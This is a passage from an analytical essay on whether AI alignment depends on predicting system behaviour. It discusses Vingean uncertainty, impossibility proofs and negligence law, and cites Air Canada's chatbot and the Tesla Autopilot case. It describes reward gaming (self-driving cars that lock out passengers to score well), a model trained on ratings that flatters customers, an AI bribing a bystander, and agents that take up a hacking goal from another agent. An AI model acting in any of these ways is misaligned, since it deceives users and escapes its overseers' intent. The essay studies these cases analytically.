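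Still, checking one particular program can be extremely hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. One with five internal states and two symbols has at most ten rules, yet the record holder runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, there were still about forty five-state programs that nobody could prove would run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024, but the six-state record that Alfonseca and colleagues cited was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

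They also admitted that people run billions of ordinary programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to a missile launch, but people are confident that it won't. Most of this confidence comes from experience, which can mislead when circumstances change, as it did when software with an excellent record on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5.

### Strategic harm and unintended drift

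*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) objects that the usual concept of misalignment covers every unforeseen disaster, including the Ariane 5 explosion and climate change, and so would class all technology as unsafe. The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it to earn more reward.

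They began by turning the usual concept into a definition. Imagine a verifier that looks at a sequence of states of the world, s, and gives it a 1 if it is compatible with human interests and a 0 if it is not. A reward is aligned if every way of behaving that comes close to earning the maximum reward satisfies

P[verifier(s) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the largest acceptable probability of a catastrophe. Now suppose that a company sells millions of driverless cars that work exactly as designed. Professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. If the unrest is bad enough and likely enough, the cars fail the definition. But the same could happen with any machine that replaces workers, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not think this was what people meant by an alignment problem. They gave the methane from cattle as another example of a harm that nobody intended.

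They proposed separating strategic misalignment from what they called agnostic misalignment. In strategic misalignment, the system changes the world during training to earn more reward. In agnostic misalignment, training leaves the world unchanged, and the harm comes later as a side effect of using the finished product. They classed binge-watching on Netflix as agnostic because the recommendation system had only learned what viewers liked, and the habit appeared after its release.

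Their example of strategic misalignment also involves driverless cars, which this time continue to learn on the road. The reward is

R = c₁ · safety + c₂ · usefulness + c₃ · comfort,

where the c's are weights. Safety is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. Usefulness is minus the average amount by which the car drives below the legal speed, and comfort is minus the average jerkiness of the ride. The best possible total is therefore 0. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off along the highway, smoothly and at exactly the legal speed. They have no accidents and no passengers to disturb them, so their score is almost perfect. The designers forgot to include a reward for carrying anyone.

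Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved that learning from a fixed set of data is never strategic in their sense. A model that learns to label photographs cannot influence which photographs it will see next, so training cannot reward it for changing them. For systems that learn by trial and error in a simulator, they showed how many examples of the system's behavior a person would have to inspect. If the person finds nothing wrong in at least

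ln(1/ν) / δ

randomly chosen examples, then the harmful share is at most δ, with confidence 1 − ν. This is the calculation behind the online shop's 500 test messages, and it works only if people can recognize harm when they see it. And if the system learns in the real world, collecting the examples may itself be dangerous.

The proof about fixed data is less reassuring than it sounds. The verifier checks the photographs and their correct labels but never the model's answers, so a model that mislabels every tumor would still pass. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would reply that this is an ordinary error. That is fair, but then "safe" means only that training did not reward the system for changing the world. A system can also lose this guarantee when it is retrained. If Netflix retrains its system on what people watched after seeing its recommendations, and rewards it for the hours they spend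 watching, the system can earn reward by encouraging binge-watching.

Whatever its faults, the distinction between strategic behavior and side effects does not depend on foreseeability. The designers did not foresee the empty cars, and Netflix may not have foreseen binge-watching, but only the cars' behavior is strategic. Farmers can now predict their cattle's methane quite well, but it is still a side effect.

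### A random number generator and a model that flatters

The pseudo-random generator also counts against the claim that every system with unforeseeable outcomes needs alignment. If a lottery uses one to pick the winner, nobody can foresee who will become rich. But the generator's specification only requires that every ticket have the same chance, and engineers can check that.

A defender can answer that fairness is the property people care about here, and that it is foreseeable. On this narrower version of the claim, a system needs alignment if its developers cannot foresee the properties that matter. The Therac-25 is then a better counterexample, because its makers failed to foresee whether it would injure patients, which mattered most. It needed corrected code and some hardware circuits. Calling those fixes alignment would make the word cover all debugging, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues'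 complaint would then apply.

A system can need alignment even when its behavior is foreseeable, contrary to the claim that only unforeseeable systems do. Suppose the online shop trains its language model on customers' ratings, and customers give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. The model learns to tell everyone that they are right, even a customer who says that the shop's return policy is illegal. After a week the developer can predict this behavior almost every time, but she never wanted it, and predicting it does not tell her how to get rid of it. If she rewards the model for disagreeing, it may start to contradict customers who are right.

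Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagined a chatbot that resembles this model but is more sinister. It is rewarded for making people happy and learns that people are happier when they are less intelligent, so it encourages a life of carelessness and fun. Someone who checked the conversations might see only cheerful people.

The developer would have the same problem even if she had read about other models that flatter their users and expected the flattery before she trained hers. So the claim fails as it stands, even if a defender says that she did not foresee the flattery.

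The defenders' best answer is to concede that the difference is one of degree and say that what matters is which methods of assurance still work. With the flattering model, as with the mistaken refund promise, the developer has no faulty line of code to find and delete. Turing noticed a similar difference in 1950. He wrote that people who use a machine for ordinary computation try to have a clear picture of its state at every moment, which they can achieve only "with a struggle". He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behavior to some extent.

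The Therac-25 falls somewhere in between, because reading the code was enough to be confident about some parts of the program but not others. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes how, after the accidents, AECL hired a consultant to read the parts of the code that could cause the worst harm. He found no way for the parts that turned off the beam and calibrated the dose to go wrong. He found no faults in the parts that spread the beam and selected its energy either, but they were too complicated for him to be confident about them. AECL therefore added hardware protection that worked independently of the computer.

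Developers cannot yet read a language model's parameters well enough to rule out flattery. Outside protection is also harder to add than it was for the Therac-25, because no instrument measures flattery nearly as well as a dosimeter measures radiation.

If the difference is one of degree, it need not match the boundary between hand-written and learned systems. A model that predicts delivery times from distance and weight may have only three learned numbers, and an engineer can check all of them in a minute. The same engineer might need years to understand a payroll program that dozens of people have patched since the 1980s.

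## The view that a system's aim matters more than its surprises

Some writers argue that the important thing to know about a system is its aim, and that its surprises matter only when they hide that aim. The developer at the online shop could predict her flattering model almost every time, and it still did something she never wanted. A passenger in a strange city can't predict which turns a good driver will take, but the driver still gets him where he wants to go. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the best-known version of this view in essays from 2008 onward. Critics reply that nobody can know a system's aim without first being able to predict the system.

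### Knowing the destination but not the route

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will go at any intersection, yet he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and had to make different turns. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by calculating forward from where they are now. The passenger can predict the arrival without working out the route, because he only has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

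Yudkowsky also imagined Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to predict the next move can only pick the one that looks best to him, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both of them. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still lets him predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

The name "Vingean uncertainty" comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, from a website that explained alignment theory, takes a more hopeful view. The more intelligent people believe a program is, the less confident they are of predicting its exact actions, but the more confident they are of the final outcome.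 They may also understand its methods without knowing its aim. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

Some readers of "Belief in Intelligence" found all this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C shows the same pattern. Nobody can say when it will turn on the heating, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. A control system varies its actions to keep a particular result steady. The reader thought the only difference was that we know what determines a thermostat's actions, whereas we have to rely on Kasparov's record.

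This comparison makes the idea of a system having an aim somewhat less mysterious, but it does not refute the view. It shows that having an aim is not enough to make a system need alignment. A thermostat's aim is the temperature set on its dial, and anyone who dislikes that temperature can change it.

Another reader brought up pinball. The ball's path is very hard to calculate, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity, which pulls it there, is not intelligent. Someone answered that if you knew the odds of every bounce, you could prove from them that the ball would reach the bottom. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not let you predict who wins.

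### RandomBlue

Arbital's example of RandomBlue makes that last point precise. Suppose an observer watches Deep Blue play chess and, before each of its moves, assigns a probability to every legal move. Even if she is bad at chess, she can give each of 20 legal moves 5 percent and be well calibrated, meaning that the moves she gives 5 percent are played 5 percent of the time. RandomBlue is a second player that, in the same position, picks its move at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players.

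A simplified case shows how different the results can be. Say that a position offers three plausible moves, one of which keeps a winning game while the other two throw it away. The observer can't tell which is which, so she gives each a probability of one third. Deep Blue works out the winning move and plays it. RandomBlue in effect rolls a die. For any one of the three moves, her average Brier score is

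⅓ × (⅓ − 1)² + ⅔ × (⅓ − 0)² ≈ 0.22

whichever player she is watching. But after ten such positions in a row, Deep Blue is still winning, and the chance that RandomBlue would have got this far is (⅓)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. The observer knows this before the game begins.

Her list leaves out the connection between a move and its value. She expects Deep Blue to play the winning move, whichever that is, but RandomBlue favors good moves only as far as she can recognize them.

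Surprising moves by the two players therefore have opposite implications. Let EU[x] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning if it plays x. Someone who predicts x expects EU[x] to be greater than EU[y] for every other move y. If Deep Blue instead plays z, which she thought unlikely, she learns that EU[z] is greater than EU[x]. Perhaps x was worse than she thought, but z also had to beat every other move, so z is probably better than she thought, and she should expect Deep Blue's opponent to do worse. When RandomBlue plays z, she learns only the result of a die roll. She had a reason for ranking z low, so she should expect RandomBlue to lose sooner.

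This proves that the forecaster's predictions of each move as it comes up leave out some of what she believes about the result. The gap exists only because she cannot do all the computation, as with the distant digit of π. With unlimited computing power, she would put all her probability on the moves Deep Blue will play, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

The example makes it harder to draw the dividing line at unforeseeable outputs, because two programs can be equally hard to predict move by move even though one wins and the other loses. Inspecting single outputs can also miss a bad aim. Suppose the shop's developer compares two customer-service models whose replies she can predict equally well. The first picks at random from several plausible replies, and the second picks whichever will keep the customer spending. She might read a thousand replies from each, one at a time,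 without being able to tell the models apart.

RandomBlue shows the value of knowing a system's aim, but not how to identify that aim. The observer assumed that Deep Blue was trying to win because people had built it to win and had watched it do so.

### Tic-tac-toe, pinball and the air conditioner

The pattern fails in very simple games. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gave the example of tic-tac-toe, in which even a superhuman player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, and none of its moves would puzzle that human. He added that this holds only while the player is limited to moves on the board. A program that could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent would have options that tic-tac-toe strategy doesn't cover.

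An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the chessboard, but the novice can be quite sure that it won't knock the board over. An agent is strongly uncontainable if people would not recognize its winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand running river water over its surfaces, but they would not recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the physics behind it.

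A system can also be unpredictable without being especially capable. Yudkowsky noted that a program might search among possibilities that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than people overall. Similarly, a clerk can easily pick two enormous prime numbers and write down first their product and then the primes, but predicting the primes from the product may be beyond every computer on Earth. Even equally capable agents may be unable to predict each other. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a result by the economists Foster and Young that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from their observed actions.

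In other tasks, greater ability does not make the result easier to foresee. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts tic-tac-toe and chess with pinball. Anyone can predict that a pinball will eventually drop, but if it bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, no intelligence can plan the shot, because tiny errors in measuring its path grow too fast. A superhuman player would have to react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Predicting the weather more than ten days ahead is impossible for the same reason. Deep Blue could combine puzzling moves with a predictable result partly because chess is too hard for people to play perfectly, but not so chaotic that skill stops helping.

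### Vinge's Principle

The usual explanation for why people cannot predict Deep Blue's moves is that anyone who could predict them exactly could play at least as well by making the same moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to say that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle applies only when the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the programmer is predicting without the help of a machine.

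The principle creates a problem for anyone who designs a system more capable than themselves, including an AI that designs its own successor. The designer has to approve the design without knowing what the new system will do, and can reason about its actions only in general terms, for instance by showing that the system will take an action only after checking that it serves the goal.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why it is hard to describe mathematically how a reasoner could trust a system without predicting its actions. The standard theory of rational choice cannot describe uncertainty about something that could be calculated, such as a distant digit of π, so a reasoner who knew that its successor would act rationally would also have to know exactly what the successor would do. When the paper appeared, formal results covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as satisficers,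 which accept any option that is good enough. Relying on a system's aim instead of predicting its actions therefore depends on a kind of reasoning that theorists had only partly worked out.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the principle into a short impossibility proof. He defined unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals.

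1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

This is Arbital's argument about Deep Blue without the two qualifications, and it has a problem when the predictor can use a machine. A reader of Arbital pointed out that a person could do all of Deep Blue's computations on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so someone checking one a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. If this counts as predicting the move, the third step implies that anyone patient enough to finish is as good at chess as Deep Blue. If it doesn't count, the proof covers only people who have to predict in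 time and without a computer. That version is plausible, but it doesn't cover developers, who have computers.

Scott Aaronson considered the general case in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), which is about free will. To predict Bob, Alice needs only "a bit more" computing power than he has, but she must not tell him her prediction, because he could then do something else. By this standard, a developer with a copy of a model, its input and a slightly faster computer can predict what the model will do, however intelligent it is.

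The proof also fails against a predictor who forecasts only a property. Knowing that Deep Blue will win does not tell anyone which pawn to push, so the second step does not follow. A forecaster who knew enough properties could work out the move, since the answers to five yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of 32 moves. But knowing who will win reveals very little about the move.

Yampolskiy accepted most of this. He wrote that people can still make better-than-random forecasts and can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the intermediate steps. He also suggested, as a simple heuristic, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because it surprises the observer as often as Deep Blue does but plays much worse.

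He concluded that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible. The proof doesn't support this, since safety is a property and the proof is about specific actions. His better argument, made elsewhere in the paper, is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and most of them have bad side effects. For example, a driver who takes a short cut through a playground still gets his passenger to the airport. Knowing Deep Blue's aim was enough for safety because nothing it did on the board could hurt anyone. For a system that acts in the world, people would also need to know what it will avoid.

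*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that Vingean uncertainty also makes it hard to write concrete stories about AI catastrophe, because nobody can predict the specific actions of a system more capable than themselves. Similarly, a chess novice can't predict how Deep Blue will beat him, but he has excellent evidence that it aims to win and is able to. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe can therefore reasonably leave out the specific actions, but should still give evidence about the system's aim and ability.

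### Three meanings of "utility function"

In "Pessimism about AI Safety", Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reverse this view and hold that prediction is more basic than alignment. The prediction problem is to find a method for telling whether running a given AI system will lead to an outcome that people would accept. The acceptable outcomes might be all those in which humanity survives or, more narrowly, all those in which the system does not lie to its operators. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that anyone who knows a system is aligned already knows what kinds of outcome it will work toward, so nobody can solve the alignment problem without solving the prediction problem.

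They agree with Yudkowsky that nobody needs to predict the exact next move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. But they object to the idea that knowing the system's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers, removes the need for prediction. They think this idea assumes what it is supposed to prove under each of three possible meanings of "utility function".

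A system's aim may be just a summary of how it behaves, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. On this reading, people can know that a system does not want to hurt anyone only if they already know that it tends not to, so it is circular to infer its behavior from its aim.

The charge of circularity is too strong, because a summary of past behavior can predict future behavior. Chess fans learned what Kasparov was trying to do from his old games and used it to predict new ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behavior by treating it as having goals and beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this approach as increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Such predictions rest on ordinary induction, so they are weak in situations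 unlike any in the record. They are also of little use if the first exception is a disaster.

On the second reading, a utility function is something the system picks up in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers assume it has learned to value reaching the square. After they release it, it finds some red paint and begins to paint the ground, because it had learned to value red floor. Its behavior in the maze fitted both aims equally well. The inner alignment problem is the task of making the learned aim match the intended one.

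This reading fits today's models best, and here the objection is hard to answer. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter restatement, Kuhn wrote that people can find out what a system has learned by running it, which is fine for a chess program but not for a system that might be dangerous. For such a system, they need a way to predict what it has learned without running it. In principle they could look for the aim inside the network, but a participant in the discussion of Kuhn's post thought such research was nowhere near able to do this.

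Some aims don't come from training. *Math for AI safety* mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. Knowing exactly what aims the agents had learned in training would not have been enough to foresee this one without also knowing what messages they would receive.

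The last possibility is that engineers write the utility function into the system by hand. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but they call it a technological fantasy. The most promising systems have only a formula for measuring their errors in training, which reveals little about what they will do afterward. Deep Blue, the standard example of Vingean uncertainty, did have a hand-written formula for judging positions, so people could read its aim in its code. Its case gives little reason to be as confident about a trained model.

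They may even have granted too much. The designers of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' imaginary cars wrote the whole reward themselves, in three terms, and were still astonished when the cars drove off empty. What a system does also depends on its beliefs. In the usual mathematical picture, which *Math for AI safety* sets out, an agent has a rule

T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

for how likely each next state of the world, zₜ₊₁, is if it takes the action aₜ in the state zₜ. It chooses the actions that this rule predicts will turn out best. If the rule is wrong, a good aim can lead to bad actions. A driver who sincerely wants to reach the airport, but does not know that it moved last year, will deliver the passenger to an empty field.

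### Does alignment depend on prediction?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still have a good point about knowledge after the three readings. Nobody can justifiably call a system aligned without being able to predict something about what it will do. But knowing whether a system is aligned is different from making it aligned, as the example of the flattering model shows.

A good enough predictor would still have helped the shop's developer. She could have trained fifty versions of the model, applied the predictor to each and kept one that it predicted would behave acceptably. If one version in fifty is acceptable, prediction and some patience will substitute for alignment. If only one in a billion is, she would have to train too many models to find it, and she still needs a way to train a model that has the right aim.

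*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a follow-up to the essay, tries to show that both tasks get harder as systems improve. It first gives a new version of Yampolskiy's proof, arguing that a less intelligent predictor cannot predict a more intelligent agent's actions because doing so requires capturing the agent's better model of its environment. It then argues that the predictor could not make up for this by being simpler or faster, because training pushes capable agents toward speed and compactness too, and artificial networks are already much faster than people. The argument may hold for an unaided human, but a developer can run a copy of the system, which includes its model of the world, without having to understand that model.

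The follow-up then argues that people should try to predict a system's goals instead of its actions, which is close to Yudkowsky's position. It adds that this prediction has to become more accurate as the system becomes more capable. Here it relies on a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: under plausible assumptions, if a system pursues a fixed goal that leaves out some of what people care about, pushing that goal far enough eventually makes people worse off than if the system had done nothing. A weak system may never pursue a slightly wrong goal far enough to do this harm, but a powerful one may, so an error in predicting the goal that was once harmless becomes dangerous.

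### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the prediction problem may have no solution for highly intelligent systems. Their argument starts from deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against a belief or an action.

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety predictor for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that affect safety.
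3. So there can be no such predictor.

They define predicting a deliberation as knowing its result before going through it. They do not prove the first premise, but rely on the intuition that a decision depends on the reasons and that nobody can get the result without weighing them. They allow that an observer with enough knowledge of someone's brain might predict whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the person choosing could not save time by using this method on himself, because working out the answer from his brain states would take far more computation than making up his mind.

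The second premise rests on three claims: that the predictor covers the deliberations that matter for safety, that an intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety predictor has to be simpler than the system it predicts. If all three are true, the system could cut its thinking short by consulting the predictor, which the first premise rules out.

The word "certainty" is a weak point, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognize. If the predictor only has to be right with high probability, the first premise would have to say that nobody can predict their own decisions even with high probability. They find this implausible, since a person can be fairly confident without much thought that he will not have ice cream for dinner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also formally models agents that predict their own actions along with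 what they will observe, partly because other agents around them are trying to predict them. So the argument applies at most to provable safety and does not rule out probabilistic forecasts.

Even if the first premise is only about what can be known with certainty, it is false of many properties. The shop's chess engine cannot predict its move before it has searched, but it could report in advance, with certainty, that the move will be legal. Most people can be as sure as they are of anything that they won't poison their dinner guests, whatever they decide to serve. A safety predictor needs to forecast only whether the result will be in S. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that the engine never weighs reasons for illegal moves, whereas a general intelligence might weigh reasons for anything, including harming people. In that case the argument applies only to systems that consider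 whether to harm people, and it gives developers a reason to build systems that don't.

One of their two replies to people who would settle for probabilities is that the stakes are so high that the forecaster must be able to prove how large the error could be. The formula from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does give such a limit. It would take about three million cases without harm to be 95 percent confident that harm happens in at most one case in a million, which is difficult though possible. But the limit no longer holds if the system meets a kind of case it wasn't tested on, as a highly capable system probably would.

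Their other reply uses the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it to mean that anything that controls an AI system must have the same structure as that system, and would therefore be at least as complicated and need just as much checking. The theorem shows only that the simplest of the best regulators responds in a fixed way to each state of the thing it regulates, and that response may be the same for many states. A thermostat turns on the heating at every temperature below 20°C and contains nothing that resembles the room. Likewise, the shop's check on denials has to recognize a denial but doesn't have to reproduce the model that issued it.

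The claim that a safety predictor must be simpler than the system is also doubtful. A copy of the system running on a separate computer can predict what the system will do, and it is just as complex. The system could not use the copy to save thinking, because the copy takes just as long to reach an answer, so the second premise fails. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this possibility but worry about a regress. If the predictor is itself a general intelligence, people would need another predictor to tell them whether it is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say people would need a predictor that is "stupid but complex", and they regard the claim that one exists as mere stipulation.

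Mathematical proofs come close to fitting this description. The proof that an operating system follows its specification can be far longer than the operating system, and a small, simple program can check it line by line. Neither the proof nor the checker deliberates, so there is no regress. Nobody has such a proof for the conduct of a large language model, or an exact statement of what it should prove, but an argument for impossibility has to show that such a proof could not exist.

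Another possible solution is to build systems that cannot use their own safety predictor, perhaps because they cannot access their own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, since they do not know how to build an agent that can learn flexibly but can never learn this one thing. An operator can at least keep a model's parameters in files the model has no permission to read, although a system that is good at breaking into computers might read them anyway.

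In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn later called the intuition-based argument "inessential" to the main point. He blamed the neglect of the original essay partly on its length and partly on its April Fools' Day release. One commenter replied that he had long ago given up on guarantees of safety and thought most of the alignment community was in a similar position. Kuhn answered that learning that alignment requires prediction should still make people more pessimistic. That depends on whether they had been counting on a system's values to make prediction unnecessary. Yudkowsky, at least, treated knowledge of its aim as a way to predict the result.

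Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's page at FAU, the university where he works, does not list the essay among his recent publications. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, a journal article on a related subject, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the view that misaligned AI with general abilities could be catastrophic, but also argue that aligned AI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. If a system reliably does what its users intend, all its developers know about its aim is that it will match the users'. To foresee what it will do, they would have to foresee who will use it and what those people will want.

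## The legal view: what a developer should have foreseen

Courts have long expected manufacturers to foresee who will use their products and how those people will misuse them. Much of this expectation comes from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. An injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss by doing so. Foreseeability helps courts decide whether the duty existed and whether the carelessness counts as the legal cause of the loss.

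Legally, harm is foreseeable if a careful person in the defendant's position ought to have foreseen it, whether or not the defendant did. This standard specifies who is doing the predicting, which arguments about alignment often leave out. AECL's engineers may have believed that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone, but a court would ask whether careful engineers would have believed it.

A careful person does not guard against every foreseeable harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, proposed that someone is careless if they skip a precaution when

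B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The online shop's model might make about sixty wrong refund promises in ten thousand messages. If each one costs a customer $100, the expected loss is $6,000, and a developer who could have prevented it with a $500 check was careless. She does not need to know which sixty customers it will be.

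### The kind of harm and its exact course

Negligence law usually requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, but not the way it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore. It fell into the hole and exploded, and one boy was badly burned. Nobody would have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child.

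A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. A worker had knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. It splashed nobody, but a minute or two later a then-unknown chemical reaction threw the liquid over a man standing nearby. The judges decided that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, so he lost, although either would have burned him. The result can depend on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm.

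The same choice arises with a language model. Its developer can foresee that it will make some false promises about refunds, but not that it will make one to a particular customer on a particular day. In a similar case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal reached this finding even though Air Canada had not explained what kind of program the chatbot was.

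Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat unforeseeable behavior as a reason for developers to do more work, but negligence law treats unforeseeable harm as a reason to excuse them. If developers could escape liability because nobody can predict a neural network, they would benefit from the feature that makes the network worrying. The rule that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable closes most of this loophole, but a court can describe the kind too broadly. Everyone can foresee that a popular model will harm someone. If that were enough, developers would have to pay for every harm, so the description needs to be specific enough to suggest a precaution.

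### Rane's foreseeability paradox

In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Sunayana Rane argues that courts should not expect ordinary people to foresee what AI will do. The paradox is that the companies that could foresee the harm have the least reason to look for it.

People predict one another by imagining what the other person thinks and wants. This works fairly well because they have similar bodies and experiences, and often the same culture, but they do the same with anything that talks like a person. Fluent people usually have good sense, but a model can be fluent without it. Rane thinks preference tuning makes this worse, because human raters mark down obvious falsehoods and the believable ones survive. People also confided in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that ran on hand-written rules, so they can misjudge ordinary software in this way too.

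A learned system may rely on a pattern that no user would guess. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognize wolves but actually relied on snow in the background. Another example is Anthropic's Claude, which stocked an office vending machine with tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one, which makes this less strange.

Developers have the time, computing power and access to find such patterns. They also face competitors and have trade secrets and a reputation to protect. OpenAI released a long report on the risks of GPT-4 in 2023, and its rivals publish similar ones, so Rane goes too far in writing that the main companies publish no such tests. The companies still largely choose what to test and what to leave out.

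Rane's remedy is a set of presumptions, which are things a court or regulator assumes until someone proves otherwise. An old rule of negligence works in a similar way. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window, the person it hits does not have to show who let go of it, and the owner of the warehouse has to explain. Rane proposes three main presumptions about AI:

- People will wrongly credit AI systems with human qualities, so developers have to allow for this mistake when they test for safety.
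- AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior and falls well outside what people expect of one another.
- Nobody should use AI for decisions that have a significant chance of harming people.

A company could rebut the presumptions by publishing detailed studies of how its system behaves and fails. Better still, independent testers could try the system on a representative sample of its real uses. Outsiders should be able to check the data and code behind the tests, confidentially if necessary. Rane also wants a new review whenever someone puts a system to a new use, and cites a tool for bail decisions that its makers later sold for sentencing.

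Under the second presumption, a court would treat AI as "foreseeably unforeseeable". The developer could no longer say that nobody could have predicted the accident, because she knew beforehand that she could not predict the system. The comparison with people is doubtful. Rane's examples show that AI makes strange mistakes, but not that it makes many, and a shop may know its model's error rate much better than a new clerk's.

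### Self-driving cars and the Autopilot verdict

One of Rane's main examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and the car did not account for jaywalking. Rane argues that this was not an ordinary programming error, because such a car learns from data, and that its blind spot might have been even narrower, such as jaywalkers with red hair. A pedestrian could not have guessed that the car had such a blind spot, but the company could have tested for it.

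Federal investigators found that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and that whenever the software reclassified the woman, it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. These were largely engineers' choices, which strengthens the case that Uber should have foreseen the danger but makes the crash a poor example of mysterious learned behavior.

The driver's behavior was the most predictable part of the Tesla case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which could steer and control the car's speed while the driver was supposed to watch the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her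 boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes.

The claims that went to trial were for strict product liability, which makes even a careful manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Foreseeability still mattered, because Florida courts use it to decide what counts as a defect. One test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks.

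Tesla had plenty of evidence about what drivers would do. Its manual told them to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere. General Motors had already restricted its own system to suitable roads. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that owners shared ways to fool the sensor that checked for hands on the wheel, such as wedging an orange into the wheel.

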